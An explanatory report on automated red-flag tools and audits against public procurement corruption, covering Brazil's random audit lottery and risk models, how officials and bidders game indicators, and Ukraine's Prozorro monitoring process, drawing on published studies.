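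The tools have found real wrongdoing, but it is unclear how often their flags are right, because nobody published a count of the alerts that led nowhere. ContÁgil, a tool of the federal tax authority, helped to trace the shell companies and middlemen in the Car Wash investigation, a huge bribery inquiry that began in 2014. It could do in an hour what took an inspector a week. Rosie, a bot that volunteers built to check the expense claims of members of Brazil's lower house, flagged more than 3,000 suspicious claims in three months. The volunteers reported 629 of these, involving 216 politicians, to the house. Some claims included alcohol, and one meal receipt was equivalent to 12 kg of food. Politicians apologised publicly and promised to repay the money.

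### Learning from the people who were caught

A model that learns from past cases needs examples with known answers, called labels. Convictions and official punishments are the obvious choice. CGU's experimental Mara model, which estimates the risk of misconduct by individual civil servants, learned from thousands of past punishments. But records like these, including Mexico's lists of sanctioned firms, leave out everyone who was not caught.

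Suppose two regions each have 1,000 towns, 200 of them corrupt. Investigators work mainly in the north and expose 100 corrupt towns there, but only 20 in the south. A model that learns from these cases will rate northern towns as five times as risky, although the true risk is the same. If investigators then follow the model, they will spend even more time in the north and produce more northern convictions for the next version to learn from.

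Testing the model on more convictions will not reveal the mistake. The new cases come from the same investigators, so the model will predict them well. The test will count every undetected crime in the south as a correct decision not to flag.

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, raises this problem in the Open Contracting Partnership's *Let's get real about AI's potential to end corruption in procurement*. He adds that it is very hard to estimate how much corruption goes undiscovered, and that criminal cases can take years to become final, so recent cases can't yet be labelled with certainty. He concludes that agencies may often have to discard old data, because models trained on it would keep missing the more sophisticated schemes.

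Random audits largely avoid this problem because a lottery decides which towns auditors visit, so the selection doesn't reflect anybody's suspicions, friendships or past successes. The share of corrupt towns they find is therefore an estimate of the share in the whole country. Auditors also visit towns that a model would not have flagged, so they can measure what it misses. The results still depend on what auditors are able to find, and they can miss a cash bribe in a random audit as easily as in any other.

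### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil has run the best-known programme of this kind. In 2003 CGU began auditing how randomly chosen municipalities had spent federal money. It held the draws in public in Brasília, together with the national lottery, starting with 26 municipalities and soon moving to 60 per draw. Municipalities with up to 500,000 inhabitants were eligible. By February 2015 CGU had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, covering R$22 billion (about $5.6 billion), according to *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials.

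The chance of selection averaged 1.3% per draw, but over a mayor's four-year term it added up to between 8.6% and 26.4%, depending on the state. CGU also picked at random which projects to inspect, and its auditors could not add others on their own authority. A team of 10 to 15 spent one or two weeks in the municipality, examining accounts and checking whether buildings and services existed. In Urbano Santos, in the state of Maranhão, they visited three schools that were supposed to provide lunches and found that one had served none for a year, which software that reads tenders or budgets could not have detected. CGU published each report online and sent it to prosecutors, the police, the courts and the local council.

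The lottery also lets researchers test whether audits change behaviour, because some municipalities were drawn more than once. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) compared municipalities that CGU had audited before with municipalities facing their first audit, within each draw from July 2006 to March 2013. Chance had decided which municipalities were audited earlier, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike, and they did not differ significantly on 14 of 15 measured characteristics.

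Auditors found 7.9% fewer acts of corruption in municipalities that had been audited before. They found no clear difference in mismanagement, such as badly completed documents or poor storage of food. This is some evidence that the audits deterred deliberate wrongdoing instead of just making administrators more careful. The true effect may be larger, because municipalities audited for the first time could have learned from their neighbours' audits. Where there was a local AM radio station, each additional audited neighbour was associated with a further 7.5% drop in corruption. Avis and colleagues found no such effect in places without local media.

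Mayors seem to have feared prosecutors more than voters. An audit made later legal action (a police operation or the conviction of a mayor) about 20% more likely. Mayors who could not stand for another term responded about as much as those who could. In a model Avis and colleagues fitted to the data, the expected legal consequences accounted for 72% of the fall in corruption. They also tested whether mayors had merely become better at hiding corruption, and found no support for this.

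### Letting a model choose the towns

Random selection sends many auditors to towns that aren't corrupt. Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2021), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anti-Corruption Policy*, asked how much better CGU could do if a model picked the towns. They had audit results for 1,481 municipalities from the first 29 draws, and annual budgets, with 797 items, for every Brazilian municipality from 2001 to 2012. They counted a municipality as corrupt if auditors had found serious irregularities such as illegal procurement, fraud or over-invoicing. By that definition, 42% were corrupt at their first audit. Including possible mismanagement would have raised the figure to 76%.

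The model consists of dozens of decision trees. Each tree sorts budgets by a series of questions, such as whether property tax revenue is above a certain amount. Each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Ash and colleagues trained the model on four fifths of the audited budgets and tested it on the remaining fifth, then repeated this until they had tested all five parts. It classified 72% of the budgets correctly, compared with 58% for guessing "not corrupt" every time.

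They then simulated an audit programme that visited the municipalities with the highest predicted risk. It found about 80% more corrupt municipalities than the lottery for the same number of audits, or as many with 45% fewer audits. In the version they published in 2025, Ash and colleagues describe the gain as "almost twice as many". If random audits find corruption in 42 of every 100 municipalities, even a perfect model could find at most 2.4 times as many.

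The high base rate also raises the model's precision. In the online appendix, Ash and colleagues report that it flagged 1,734 annual budgets as corrupt and was right about 1,248 of them, a precision of 72%. It missed 993 corrupt budgets, or 44%. If a model with the same error rates screened the 500 tenders at the start of this section, of which only 25 were irregular, it would flag about 89 and be right about 14 of them. The lower base rate alone would reduce its precision to 16%.

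A more serious doubt is whether the model works as well in towns that auditors have never visited. In the main test, the model could be trained on one year of a municipality's budget and tested on another, so it may have partly relied on recognising towns from its training data. When Ash and colleagues put all of each municipality's years in either the training data or the test data, the share of correct classifications fell from 72% to about 62%. The chance that the model ranked a random corrupt budget above a random clean one fell from 78% to 63%, where random guessing would give 50%. The 80% gain may therefore be too optimistic for a programme that has to search unfamiliar towns. It also comes from a simulation with past budgets, in which no mayor could react to the model.

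Targeting also creates a political problem because the model would select some parties' mayors for audit much more often than others. Ash and colleagues adjusted the selection so that each party was audited at the same rate as before, and the gain remained similar. This answers the complaint about unequal numbers of audits, but someone must still decide which groups should be treated equally.

Since 2016 CGU has chosen some municipalities to audit by risk score. This probably makes its audits more productive, but it also makes errors harder to measure. If auditors visit only the towns that a model selects, nobody learns how much corruption there is in the others, and the next model will be trained on biased data. An agency can avoid this by continuing to choose some audits by lottery. Those audits will find less corruption each, but the agency can compare them with the rest to see how well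 the model identifies corrupt towns.

### How much can the software change?

In *New paper on procurement corruption and AI*, Sanchez-Graells argues that governments should expect "incremental improvements but not a significant transformation" in oversight and enforcement. His main reason is that the software does the same work as human officials. It can compare databases or check rules faster than they can, but it relies on information they could also have used, given time. Much of the evidence of corruption, such as political donations or hidden ownership of firms, is missing from procurement data.

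ALICE's developers would answer that auditors never have the time. According to the OECD entry, preventive audits with ALICE take days, while traditional ones take more than a year. On this point the developers have the better argument, because catching a faulty notice before the bidding can prevent a loss that auditors could only report later.

Sanchez-Graells also wrote in 2021, before auditors had language models that could read specifications and complaints. Software can do many more tasks now, but better reading doesn't supply missing ownership records or make an old list of convictions a fair sample of the corrupt.

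The evidence from Brazil supports him on what happens after an alert. Faster screening produced 1,276 alerts in 2020, but people still had to decide which audits to open, and they opened 77. Auditors at the Federal Court of Accounts, which received ALICE from CGU, complained that its messages were filling their inboxes and that they lacked the staff to check them all. Fernando Sola, who created FARO, a government tool that sorts complaints from the public, said in 2021 that he had expected it to free many staff for other work. He had come to see AI mostly as an aid, because in many cases a person still had to decide.

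The law also requires people to stay involved. Sanchez-Graells explains in the Open Contracting Partnership article that a firm excluded from public contracts is generally entitled to meaningful reasons and can challenge the decision. An official has to examine the evidence and answer for the result, not simply approve whatever the software suggests. Bidders can bribe that official as easily as before, so a government that buys the software still has to pay for controls on the official who uses it.

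## How do officials and bidders game the indicators?

Suppose the audit office investigates 2% of tenders without a red flag and 20% of those with one. In the invented town, detection would cost the works director and the friend €500,000 in lost profit, fines and ruined careers. A flag then raises their expected loss from €10,000 to €100,000, so avoiding it is worth up to €90,000 to them. If a builder in the next town will submit a cover bid in return for €5,000, they have a strong financial incentive to pay.

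The true value is lower, because an audit does not always find the fraud and evasion adds risks. The builder now knows about the scheme and may talk. If that raises the chance of detection by five percentage points, it costs the pair another €25,000, five times the price of the bid.

Heavier penalties make the fraud less attractive, but they also make avoiding the flag more valuable. With €1 million at stake, avoiding it would be worth up to €180,000. Checking more of the unflagged tenders reduces that value. If the office opened 10% of them, avoiding the flag would be worth at most €50,000.

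### Contracts valued just below a limit

Officials can often skip an open tender if a purchase is small enough. They usually estimate its value themselves before anyone has bid, so they can easily adjust the estimate to stay under the limit.

Palguta and Pertold (2016), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform of July 2006 that let officials invite five or more firms of their choice to bid on construction contracts below 20 million koruna (about $1 million). Engineers at the buying body estimated each contract's value from standard costs, but nobody enforced those costs, and firms could bid above the estimate. An official could therefore record a road worth 21 million koruna as 19.9 million and still pay the full price.

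If nobody adjusted the estimates, the number of contracts should change smoothly around the limit. In the last 750,000 koruna below it, Palguta and Pertold found 581 more construction contracts than expected from a curve fitted to the rest of the data. Some of these might have been there anyway, because officials like round numbers, so the researchers also compared contracts before and after the reform. In the last 250,000 koruna below the limit, the number rose by 156% for construction, 113% for goods and 182% for services. Palguta and Pertold roughly estimated that officials had manipulated the value of 11% of all contracts that went through the new procedure.

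The cluster was still at 20 million koruna in 2010, although construction prices had risen, so officials were responding to the limit rather than to a need for projects of a particular size. Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025), in *Discretion and political favoritism*, also found contracts concentrated just below the limits both before and after legal reforms in 2012 and 2016.

Some officials may have wanted to save time or keep out a firm that had done bad work. But Czech law then allowed companies to issue shares that belonged to whoever held the paper, so their owners could stay anonymous. After the 2006 reform, such companies became about three times as likely to win construction contracts just below the limit, an increase of roughly three percentage points. Their prices there, as a share of the estimate, were also 8.9 percentage points higher than those of firms with traceable owners.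 Palguta and Pertold had no data on the quality of the work, so could not calculate what the manipulation cost the public.

A similar test comes from Hungary, where from 2011 buyers could invite at least three firms to compete for a contract for goods or services worth less than 25 million forints (about $90,000). Szucs (2017), in *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, found that after the reform, unusually many contracts fell just below the limit and unusually few just above it. Buyers chose the invitation procedure more often when at least one bidder had connections to the governing party.

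Prices were 9% higher just below the limit than just above it, but that may simply be because corrupt or incompetent buyers clustered there. After correcting for this, Szucs estimated that the extra freedom buyers have below the limit raised prices by 8% and led them to choose firms that were 12% less productive. The published version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2024), also concludes that prices rose and productivity fell. Suppliers received almost 6 billion forints (around €20 million) from contracts just under the limit, according to *Below the radar* by the Hungarian investigative outlet Atlatszo.

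Both studies concern legal limits rather than software, but four of the seven red flags in Paraguay's system test whether buyers have stayed below such limits. A purchase by invitation also gives a watchdog less to examine, because it has no public notice or open bidding deadline.

### Purchases that auditors check less

Honest officials also have a reason to avoid scrutiny. An open auction involves many steps, and an auditor can find a mistake in any of them. In *Distortion by Audit*, Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023) tested whether this discourages officials from holding auctions. The auditors in their study were people with checklists, but software that counts red flags could create the same incentive.

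In 2011 and 2012 Chile's Comptroller, its external audit office, used a secret score to help decide which public bodies to audit. The score measured each body's importance by its budget, staff and similar features. For medium-risk bodies, the Comptroller divided the range of scores into three equal parts, and bodies in a higher part were more likely to face an audit. Bodies just above a cutoff were much like those just below it, so a sudden difference in their purchasing probably came from the audits. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

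At the cutoffs Gerardino and colleagues studied, the share of bodies the Comptroller audited jumped by 16 to 19 percentage points. The share of spending that went through auctions fell by 6.9 to 8.9 points, and the share that went to direct contracts, where the buyer picks the supplier, rose by 6.1 to 7.7 points. These figures compare all the bodies on each side of a cutoff, but only some of those above it faced an audit because of their score, so the effect of a single audit must be larger. Scaling up the estimates to account for this gives a fall of 38 to 49 points in the auction share, but Gerardino and colleagues warn that this calculation is unreliable.

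The Comptroller's staff had expected audits to increase the use of auctions, which the government was promoting. To find out what had happened, the Comptroller ran extra audits of 105 contracts in 2015 and recorded every check:

| | Auction | Direct contract |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per contract | 51 | 19 |
| Infractions found per contract | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Contracts marked for formal investigation | 24% | 12% |

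Gerardino and colleagues found nearly the same gap in checks when they compared purchases of similar size and type. Most of the gap came from the supplier selection stage, where an auction has many more steps. Officials seem to have learned from their audits that auctions would get them into more trouble.

In a survey of 213 procurement officers, fewer than 20% thought dismissal, demotion or criminal penalties were very likely after an infraction, but 66% expected a reprimand. Still, almost three quarters rated the overall consequences as at least as bad as losing 5% of their salary.

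More than half of the increase in direct contracts came from purchases that officials justified as emergencies. Auditors find this justification hard to disprove, because almost any purchase becomes urgent if the buyer waits long enough. Suppliers that had not sold to the public body in the previous four years became 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points less likely to win a contract, from a base of about 17%. Prices rose by 10% to 15% in the small group of products for which buyers had moved away from auctions and Gerardino and colleagues could compare prices, but that group is too unusual to show what happened to prices overall.

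An audit office can remove much of this incentive. It can check a random sample of the steps in each auction, so that auctions and direct contracts face the same number of checks. It can also audit more direct contracts, or examine closely whether each emergency was real. The corruption risk index already makes one such correction by counting a closed procedure as a red flag.

### Cover bids and the firms that always lose

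The Hungarian anti-corruption group K-Monitor warns in *A year of missed opportunities* (2023) that a lower share of single-bid tenders does not necessarily mean less corruption, because cover bids prevent a tender from being flagged as single-bidder. Some buyers arrange "supporting bids" or set criteria so strict that the extra bids are invalid.

The warning matters in Hungary because the government is under pressure to reduce the share of tenders with a single bidder. The European Commission treats a rate above 10% as critical, and while the EU was withholding funds, Hungary committed to reducing its rate. The public procurement authority announced that every single-bid tender would automatically trigger an investigation, according to Daily News Hungary's *Tenders with a single bidder to be declared invalid in Hungary soon*. That makes a second bid more useful, even if it is fake. The Corruption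 Research Center Budapest (CRCB, 2026) found that the rate fell in 2024 and rose again in the first nine months of 2025. The rate alone can't show whether the improvement in 2024 came from real competitors.

Firms that submit many cover bids might be detectable because they constantly lose. *Main Results*, a web page that apparently presents early findings from a project on São Paulo's state purchasing platform, identifies 2,735 "frequent losers", firms that bid repeatedly and never win. Prices were 4% to 9% higher in tenders where they took part. About 7% of the frequent losers had bid alongside firms convicted of taking part in procurement cartels, 3.5 times the share expected by chance.

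One of the tests gives reason to doubt what otherwise looks like good evidence of cover bidding. If firms coordinate, their bids should be too high or too low together. The measure of this was 5.16 for pairs of frequent losers, but 5.80 for groups that the researchers assembled at random from other bidders. Something about the tenders themselves, such as an unusually expensive job, could therefore have moved the bids together. According to *Main Results*, the contrast between frequent losers and other firms remains after a further adjustment for differences between tenders, but the page gives no figures.

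The project's later paper, *Cheap Signals, Costly Proof* (Genicolo-Martins and Azevedo, 2026), is much more sceptical. It tested whether a score for frequent losing could pick out firms that had bid alongside known cartel members. Given one such firm and one other firm, the score ranked the firm with cartel contact higher 76% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But a firm that bids in a thousand tenders has many chances both to lose and to meet a cartel member. When Genicolo-Martins and Azevedo compared only firms with similar opportunities, the figure fell to between 47% and 51%. The same thing happened on Brazil's federal platform.

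They conclude that their ranking of frequent losers is not a cartel score that other agencies could adopt. It also works poorly for new firms, which have no record of losing, so a cartel could presumably evade it by registering another company. The early price results may still reflect some cover bidding, but they do not justify treating a frequent loser as a suspect. An investigator would need the bids themselves, for example to screen them for bid rigging, and then evidence of contact between the firms.

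### Missing, late and misclassified data

Outsiders in Hungary lack the names of losing bidders. K-Monitor found that the government's bulk download leaves out the names of all the bidders, the number of invalid bids and later changes to contracts, although its electronic procurement system holds this information. Buyers' entries also go into the download uncorrected. Because buyers write tax numbers in different formats, a program may mistake one firm for two.

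Late data can be almost as useless as missing data. Chilean buyers arrange direct contracts offline and upload the details afterwards, so software on that platform could not stop such a contract before the award. Hungary created a central register of public spending, but K-Monitor found that public bodies add to it only every two months, in separate files that software cannot process automatically. It also omits local governments and state-owned companies. CRCB (2026) reported that the Hungarian procurement authority blocked automated downloads from its website in the second half of 2023. The centre had used them to collect tender results going back to 1999.

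An official can also put a purchase into a category that an indicator ignores. Hungary's official count of single-bid tenders excludes framework agreements (in which one tender sets the terms for many later purchases), purchases made under those agreements, and contracts that buyers negotiate without publishing a notice. OECD's *Improving Competitive Practices in Hungary’s Public Procurement* started with 105,788 contracts from 2017 to 2022 and had 89,663 left after removing framework agreements and negotiations without a notice. It also had to discard many records that lacked basic facts such as the number of bidders.

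There are good reasons for these exclusions, and nobody has shown how many buyers chose a procedure to avoid being counted. A blank field is also ambiguous, since it may come from an overworked clerk or a corrupt one. A watchdog could treat every blank as a red flag, so that officials would gain nothing by leaving one. This would produce many false positives in badly run town halls, but an honest town could remove the flag by filling in the form.

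### Designing rules that expect evasion

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. Moritz Hardt and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, described it as a game with two moves. First, an agency announces a rule f that assigns a result to each set of features. A person whose true features are x then changes them to y, choosing the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

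where f(y) is the benefit of the result and c(x, y) is the cost of the change. The agency should therefore choose the rule that will work best after people have reacted to it, even if another rule fits past data better.

In the invented town, avoiding the single-bidder flag is worth up to €90,000. Suppose cover bids now cost €20,000 each. The director can afford four, which makes five bids with the friend's. To make evasion cost more than it is worth, the audit office would have to flag every tender with fewer than six bids. But many honest tenders for specialised equipment attract only two or three, so this rule would overwhelm the auditors with false positives. A better solution is to rely less on features that are cheap to fake.

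Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight tried this approach in a field experiment in Kenya, described in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). They built a smartphone app that, like some digital lenders' apps, judged people by how they used their phones. They measured how hard it was for participants to change different habits, then trained a model to take this into account. When people knew the rules and could earn money by changing their behaviour, this model made better predictions than a conventional one.

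The experiment is encouraging, but its participants were ordinary phone users playing for small rewards. A contractor with €90,000 at stake would search harder for a way to game the indicators cheaply. An audit office can't test how hard each indicator is to game by paying firms to rig bids, but it can make sensible guesses. A second bid is easy to arrange if a friend owns another company. A three-week-old firm can't produce a ten-year record, although its owner may be able to buy an old company that has one.

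### Should the rules be secret?

Czech and Hungarian contracts clustered just below publicly known limits. Chilean public bodies did not cluster just below the Comptroller's secret cutoffs, and Gerardino and colleagues found no sign that anyone had manipulated the scores. This is some evidence that secrecy helps prevent gaming, although a hospital could not easily have changed its size even if it had known the formula.

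The Chilean auditors were less successful at hiding what they checked. Officials found out when they were audited, and 80% of those surveyed had learned about the process from other public bodies. The effect on auctions was about half as large in the second year, possibly in part because bodies that had not been audited had heard about the checks and changed their behaviour too.

In Brazil, some of the people CGU monitors with ALICE have a much more direct view of the system because they use it themselves. ALICE had 891 users at the end of 2024. According to Borges and colleagues, 26.1% of them (about 230) worked in bodies that CGU audits. CGU's own staff made up 44.6%, and the rest came from bodies it does not audit. CGU also plans to show alerts to buyers on the federal purchasing portal while they are still writing tender notices.

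Like the Dominican Republic's emails to buyers, such early alerts help honest officials correct mistakes, but they also let dishonest ones learn what triggers an alert. A dishonest buyer could rewrite a clause until the alert disappears, without seeing the code. Borges and colleagues report no cases of this, but a successful evasion would leave no alert for them to count.

How much harm gaming a rule does depends on what the rule measures. If a buyer avoids an alert by giving bidders 20 days instead of five, rival firms still get more time. If a buyer drops a compulsory site visit, distant firms can bid. Publishing these rules mostly improves tenders, even if officials follow them only to keep auditors away. Publishing the single-bidder rule is riskier, because an official can satisfy it with a cover bid that adds no competition. Rules that look for suspicious patterns in bids have the same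 weakness, since losing firms can easily vary their prices.

When a rule is secret, outsiders cannot notice if it spares the minister's favourite supplier, and an insider can sell it to the firms that most want to evade it. An audit office can avoid part of this problem by publishing its standards for a proper tender while keeping secret which tenders it will audit. If it picks some of them by lottery, nobody can leak those selections before the draw.

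### Does gaming make the indicators useless?

Evasion would have to be very widespread to make a good test useless. In the earlier example of 500 tenders, the test sent about 68 alerts, of which 20 were right. If half of those 20 offenders learn to evade it, the test sends about 58 alerts, of which 10 are right. Its precision falls from 30% to 17%, which is still higher than the 5% an auditor would achieve by opening tenders at random. About 18 of the 20 would have to evade the test before it did no better than chance.

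Many offenders don't try to game the indicators. Tóth (2023) compared contracts from a Hungarian cartel case with other contracts and found that the cartel's were more likely to have a single bid and less likely to have more than three. Single bidding, the simplest red flag, was still informative even though cover bids, which are meant to lose, were an obvious way to look competitive. One case can't show how common this is, and the most careful cartels may be missing from the data because they are never caught.

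Evasion can also require a larger sacrifice than paying for a cover bid. Hungarian buyers sometimes had to buy less to stay under the 25-million limit. Szucs estimates that when a politically connected firm was bidding, buyers would give up 25 percentage points more of a contract's value to be free to choose the supplier. The limit therefore made some of the worst contracts smaller but also less competitive.

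Evasion can also be detected. Palguta and Pertold suggest that auditors use clusters of estimates just below a limit to decide where to look, and a buyer whose estimates are repeatedly just under 20 million koruna is an obvious place to start. In Hungary, journalists and a procurement expert went through hundreds of tenders and found suspicious patterns around one company's contracts. According to Atlatszo's *Following our story, HUF 11 million fine imposed on tenderers* (2024), the authorities opened 15 cases and fined the bidders a total of 11.2 million forints. That averages about 750,000 forints (roughly €1,900) per case, which may be less than the bidders gained by cheating.

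Officials and bidders who evade today's checks may still be caught by later ones. The Chinese business news report *AI介入招投标预警腐败蛛丝马迹，核查定案还需人类顺藤摸瓜* (吕, 2026) describes a lighting project in the city of Jiangshan that drew 26 bidders, so a check for single-bidder contracts would not have flagged it. Years later, the city's anti-corruption body ran the old records through new software. The winner had unremarkable qualifications but unusually high marks from the evaluators. Investigators then found that the company's owner had paid 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) in bribes. The official who acted as go-between said he had thought nobody else would find out.

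According to the same report, methods of evasion will change whenever a model learns to recognise one, so agencies will have to keep updating their models. Oleksiy Aleksandrov, who heads procurement monitoring at Ukraine's State Audit Service, wrote in *Strategic goals of the State Audit Service* (2025) that the country's procedure for changing risk indicators is inflexible and lets unscrupulous buyers get around them. He gives no figures, and his proposal to let the service develop the indicators on its own would give his agency more power, but a fixed list of indicators does give buyers time to learn it.

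Faster updates will help only if the agency knows which indicators have stopped working. The agency can't learn this from alerts alone, because an indicator stops producing them both when offenders have learned to avoid it and when the problem has disappeared. Random audits can distinguish the two cases. If auditors keep finding rigged tenders among those the software passed, the agency needs a new rule.

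## What happens between an alert and a sanction?

Ukraine is a good place to follow alerts, because its auditors must publish most steps of a check on the tender's web page. By 2022 they almost never cited an alert as their reason for starting a check. They still found thousands of violations, but buyers rarely recorded a correction, and only 153 people were fined that year.

### From the platform to the auditors' queue

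A state enterprise, also called Prozorro, runs Ukraine's Prozorro platform under the economy ministry. The platform's software checks tenders against risk indicators approved by the finance ministry, such as an unusually high number of rejected bids or a missed deadline. A tender that triggers an indicator can enter a queue in the online account of the State Audit Service, a government agency that checks public spending.

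The service then decides whether to open a "monitoring", a legal check of a single purchase. *How to Improve Procurement Monitoring* (Kuts, 2023), a study for Transparency International Ukraine, gives the fullest account of this process. The group also reports suspicious tenders to the auditors, so it has its own views on which cases they should take.

The law allows five grounds for opening a monitoring. Auditors can act on a risk indicator, on information from public authorities or members of parliament, on media reports, on a tip from a civic association, or on signs of a violation that they found in Prozorro themselves. The law does not rank these grounds or set priorities among purchases. The head of an audit office, or a deputy, decides whether to open a monitoring.

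Auditors then have 15 working days to examine the purchase and publish a conclusion, but the tender continues in the meantime. If they find a violation, the buyer has five working days to correct it, object, or explain why it cannot be corrected. The buyer can also challenge the conclusion in court within ten working days. An official whose organisation corrects the violation receives no penalty.

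### Why did auditors stop citing the indicators?

Between 2020 and 2022 the auditors opened more monitorings each year, but gave a risk indicator as the reason for far fewer of them:

| Recorded ground | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' own findings | 67.57% | 79.27% | 93.94% |
| Risk indicator | 19.99% | 9.90% | 1.42% |
| Authorities and members of parliament | 9.20% | 8.66% | 4.29% |
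| Civic associations | 8.08% | 5.41% | 0.99% |
| Media | 0.93% | 0.17% | 0.05% |
| Monitorings opened | 9,960 | 10,380 | 11,920 |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some monitorings had several grounds. The number of monitorings opened because of an indicator fell from 1,990 to 169.

The audit service blamed the official queue. In November 2021 it wrote to Prozorro that a separate web tool, developed by the company Data Pass Analytics, showed 19,223 procedures with active indicators for January to October. The official queue contained only 3,084 of them. Auditors who found a suspicious tender through the web tool could not cite the indicator as grounds, so they recorded the case as their own finding.

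In July 2022 the service added that about 70% of the queue consisted of tenders that buyers had abandoned without formally closing. Some indicators fired when the buyer chose a winner and switched off once the parties signed the contract, so a tender could leave the queue before an auditor looked at it. The queue also included tenders auditors had already checked and small purchases they had no power to monitor. Some alerts were wrong because the software ignored public holidays when counting deadlines or mistook building works for goods.

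Prozorro replied that it had checked the system each time and found no fault. It said that the queue was supposed to change constantly and followed the legal rules, and that someone else was responsible for the web tool. It added that at the end of 2020 it had updated the indicators, their weights and the way the queue was formed, at the audit service's own request.

Both accounts can be true, because software can follow its rules exactly and still produce a queue that is no use to an auditor. The two totals may also measure different things. One may count everything flagged over ten months, while the other counts only the tenders still in the queue, which would be fewer.

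A rough calculation supports the auditors for 2021. If 70% of the 3,084 procedures in the queue were useless, about 925 were useful. The auditors opened 1,030 monitorings based on indicators that year, so they may have used most of the good alerts. But the 70% comes from a letter written eight months later, and the share may have been different in 2021.

In 2022 the indicators also fell behind the law. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February, Ukraine's government let public bodies buy most things without a normal tender. In October it made a new procedure, "open bidding with features", the main form of competitive purchase. The indicators did not work for this procedure, and several still covered procedures that buyers no longer used. The economy ministry and Prozorro wanted to postpone a review of the indicators until martial law ended or the rules stopped changing, but by July 2023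 Prozorro was calling for an urgent one. It had developed 11 new indicators and published their results, but auditors couldn't officially use them because they ran outside the audit service's account.

The outdated rules can't explain why the share had already halved in 2021. Monitorings opened on tips from civic associations also fell from 805 in 2020 to 118 in 2022, and those opened on media reports fell from 93 to six. A faulty queue can't explain these declines. The war may have reduced the number of tips. Auditors may also have recorded other people's information as their own findings. They already did this with complaints from firms, which the law does not recognise as a ground for monitoring. Some firms set up civic associations so that their complaints would count.

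The 93.94% therefore includes cases that began with an unofficial alert or a competitor's complaint, so it overstates how often auditors found a case unaided. Outsiders also can't tell why the service chose most of its cases, because Prozorro doesn't record any analysis the service does before opening a monitoring.

The auditors had a lot of freedom in choosing what to check, because they monitored only about 4% of the purchases they were allowed to. Some of their choices seem sensible. In 2021 that 4% made up 25% of the total value, so the average monitored purchase was about eight times as large as the average unmonitored one. Other choices were odd, such as a check on five packs of breadcrumbs that cost 65 hryvnias (less than $2). Kuts suggests this check may have been a trial of a new power.

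To show favouritism, somebody would have to compare equally suspicious tenders and find that auditors spared those of, for example, the governing party's allies. Neither the recorded grounds nor the low number of alerts that auditors pursued can show this. Brazilian auditors also open audits on only a small fraction of ALICE's alerts.

### What counts as a violation

Auditors found at least one violation in 89% of the monitorings they opened in 2020, 78% in 2021 and 66% in 2022. Kuts does not break these figures down by the ground for opening each monitoring, so they reflect the auditors' choices and can't be used to measure the indicators' precision. It would be useful to know whether auditors found more serious problems in the 169 monitorings they opened on an indicator in 2022 than in the others.

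Many of the violations were also trivial. In 2022 the most common category was "other violations", and in 1,520 monitorings it was the only category the auditors found. Kuts looked at 30 monitorings from spring 2023 that had reported such violations. In at least 12, the buyer had published the justification for the purchase on its website late or not at all. In at least seven, the buyer had used the wrong product code, such as a broader code for fuels when buying petrol. At least five involved potentially serious violations of a rule that gives bidders 24 hours to correct mistakes in their bids. A buyer can break this rule to exclude an unwanted bidder or to rescue a favoured one.

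The tender documents had similar faults. Auditors objected when a buyer called its contact an "authorised person" without giving a job title, or left out a deadline that bidders could read elsewhere on the same page. They reported groundless rejection of bids in only 61 monitorings in 2022, although they may have recorded other cases under a broader category.

One reason is that auditors can look for any breach of procurement law, and the service told Kuts that it has no list of the laws it checks. But auditors may not open a monitoring to look for terms that discriminate against bidders. Ukraine's competition authority handles those when a firm complains. An auditor who wants to report a violation can therefore find a wrong code more easily than a specification written to favor a friend of the mayor. As in Chile, this could discourage honest officials from holding open tenders.

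Until May 2023, auditors could not monitor direct contracts, the least competitive purchases, which buyers sign outside the electronic system. The audit service decided that the new power did not cover earlier contracts, so it could not monitor more than 230 billion hryvnias of large direct contracts from 2022 and 2023, although auditors could still examine them in slower inspections. By 6 August 2023, the service had opened 13 monitorings of direct contracts, while buyers had reported more than 691,000 new direct contracts.

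### From violation to fine

The next table shows what happened to the monitorings opened in 2022. The fines in the last row also include fines from other procurement inspections, because the service does not report the two separately.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Monitorings opened | 11,920 |
| Violation found | 7,870 |
| Violation recorded as fully corrected | 2,010 |
| No record of whether the buyer corrected it | 5,820 |
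| No record, and the buyer signed a contract | 5,090 |
| Of those 5,090, challenged in court | 979 |
| People fined | 153 |

A missing record does not always mean that the buyer ignored the auditors, because some buyers cancelled the tender and others may have corrected the fault without marking it in the system. But in 2,230 cases, or 28% of those with violations, the buyer neither recorded a correction nor went to court, and the parties completed the contract. In 2021 the share was 29.5%. Kuts suggests that many of these violations were too small, or discovered too late, to justify stopping the contract. If so, more than 2,000 monitorings a year produced findings that had no effect.

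Other monitorings had large effects. The audit service reported that in 2022 its work led buyers to cancel 1,311 tenders worth almost 7.9 billion hryvnias and terminate 1,281 contracts worth more than 6.7 billion. That is roughly one cancellation or termination for every three monitorings that found a violation. As with Brazil's figures, these amounts are the values of whole contracts, not savings.

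Smaller corrections were rare. In 2021, monitoring led to a lower price in five cases, worth 98,900 hryvnias in total. The law does not list the ways a buyer can correct a violation, and once the bidding is over, cancelling may be the only option left. Cancelling a sound contract because of a missing job title would cost the public more than the mistake itself did.

Buyers also have a reason to sue, because a court challenge prevents the service from seeking a fine. The law doesn't say clearly what happens if the buyer then loses. Courts can reject a conclusion for reasons unrelated to the purchase. In March 2023 a court in Rivne cancelled one because an audit office had checked a tender outside its own region and could not prove it had permission.

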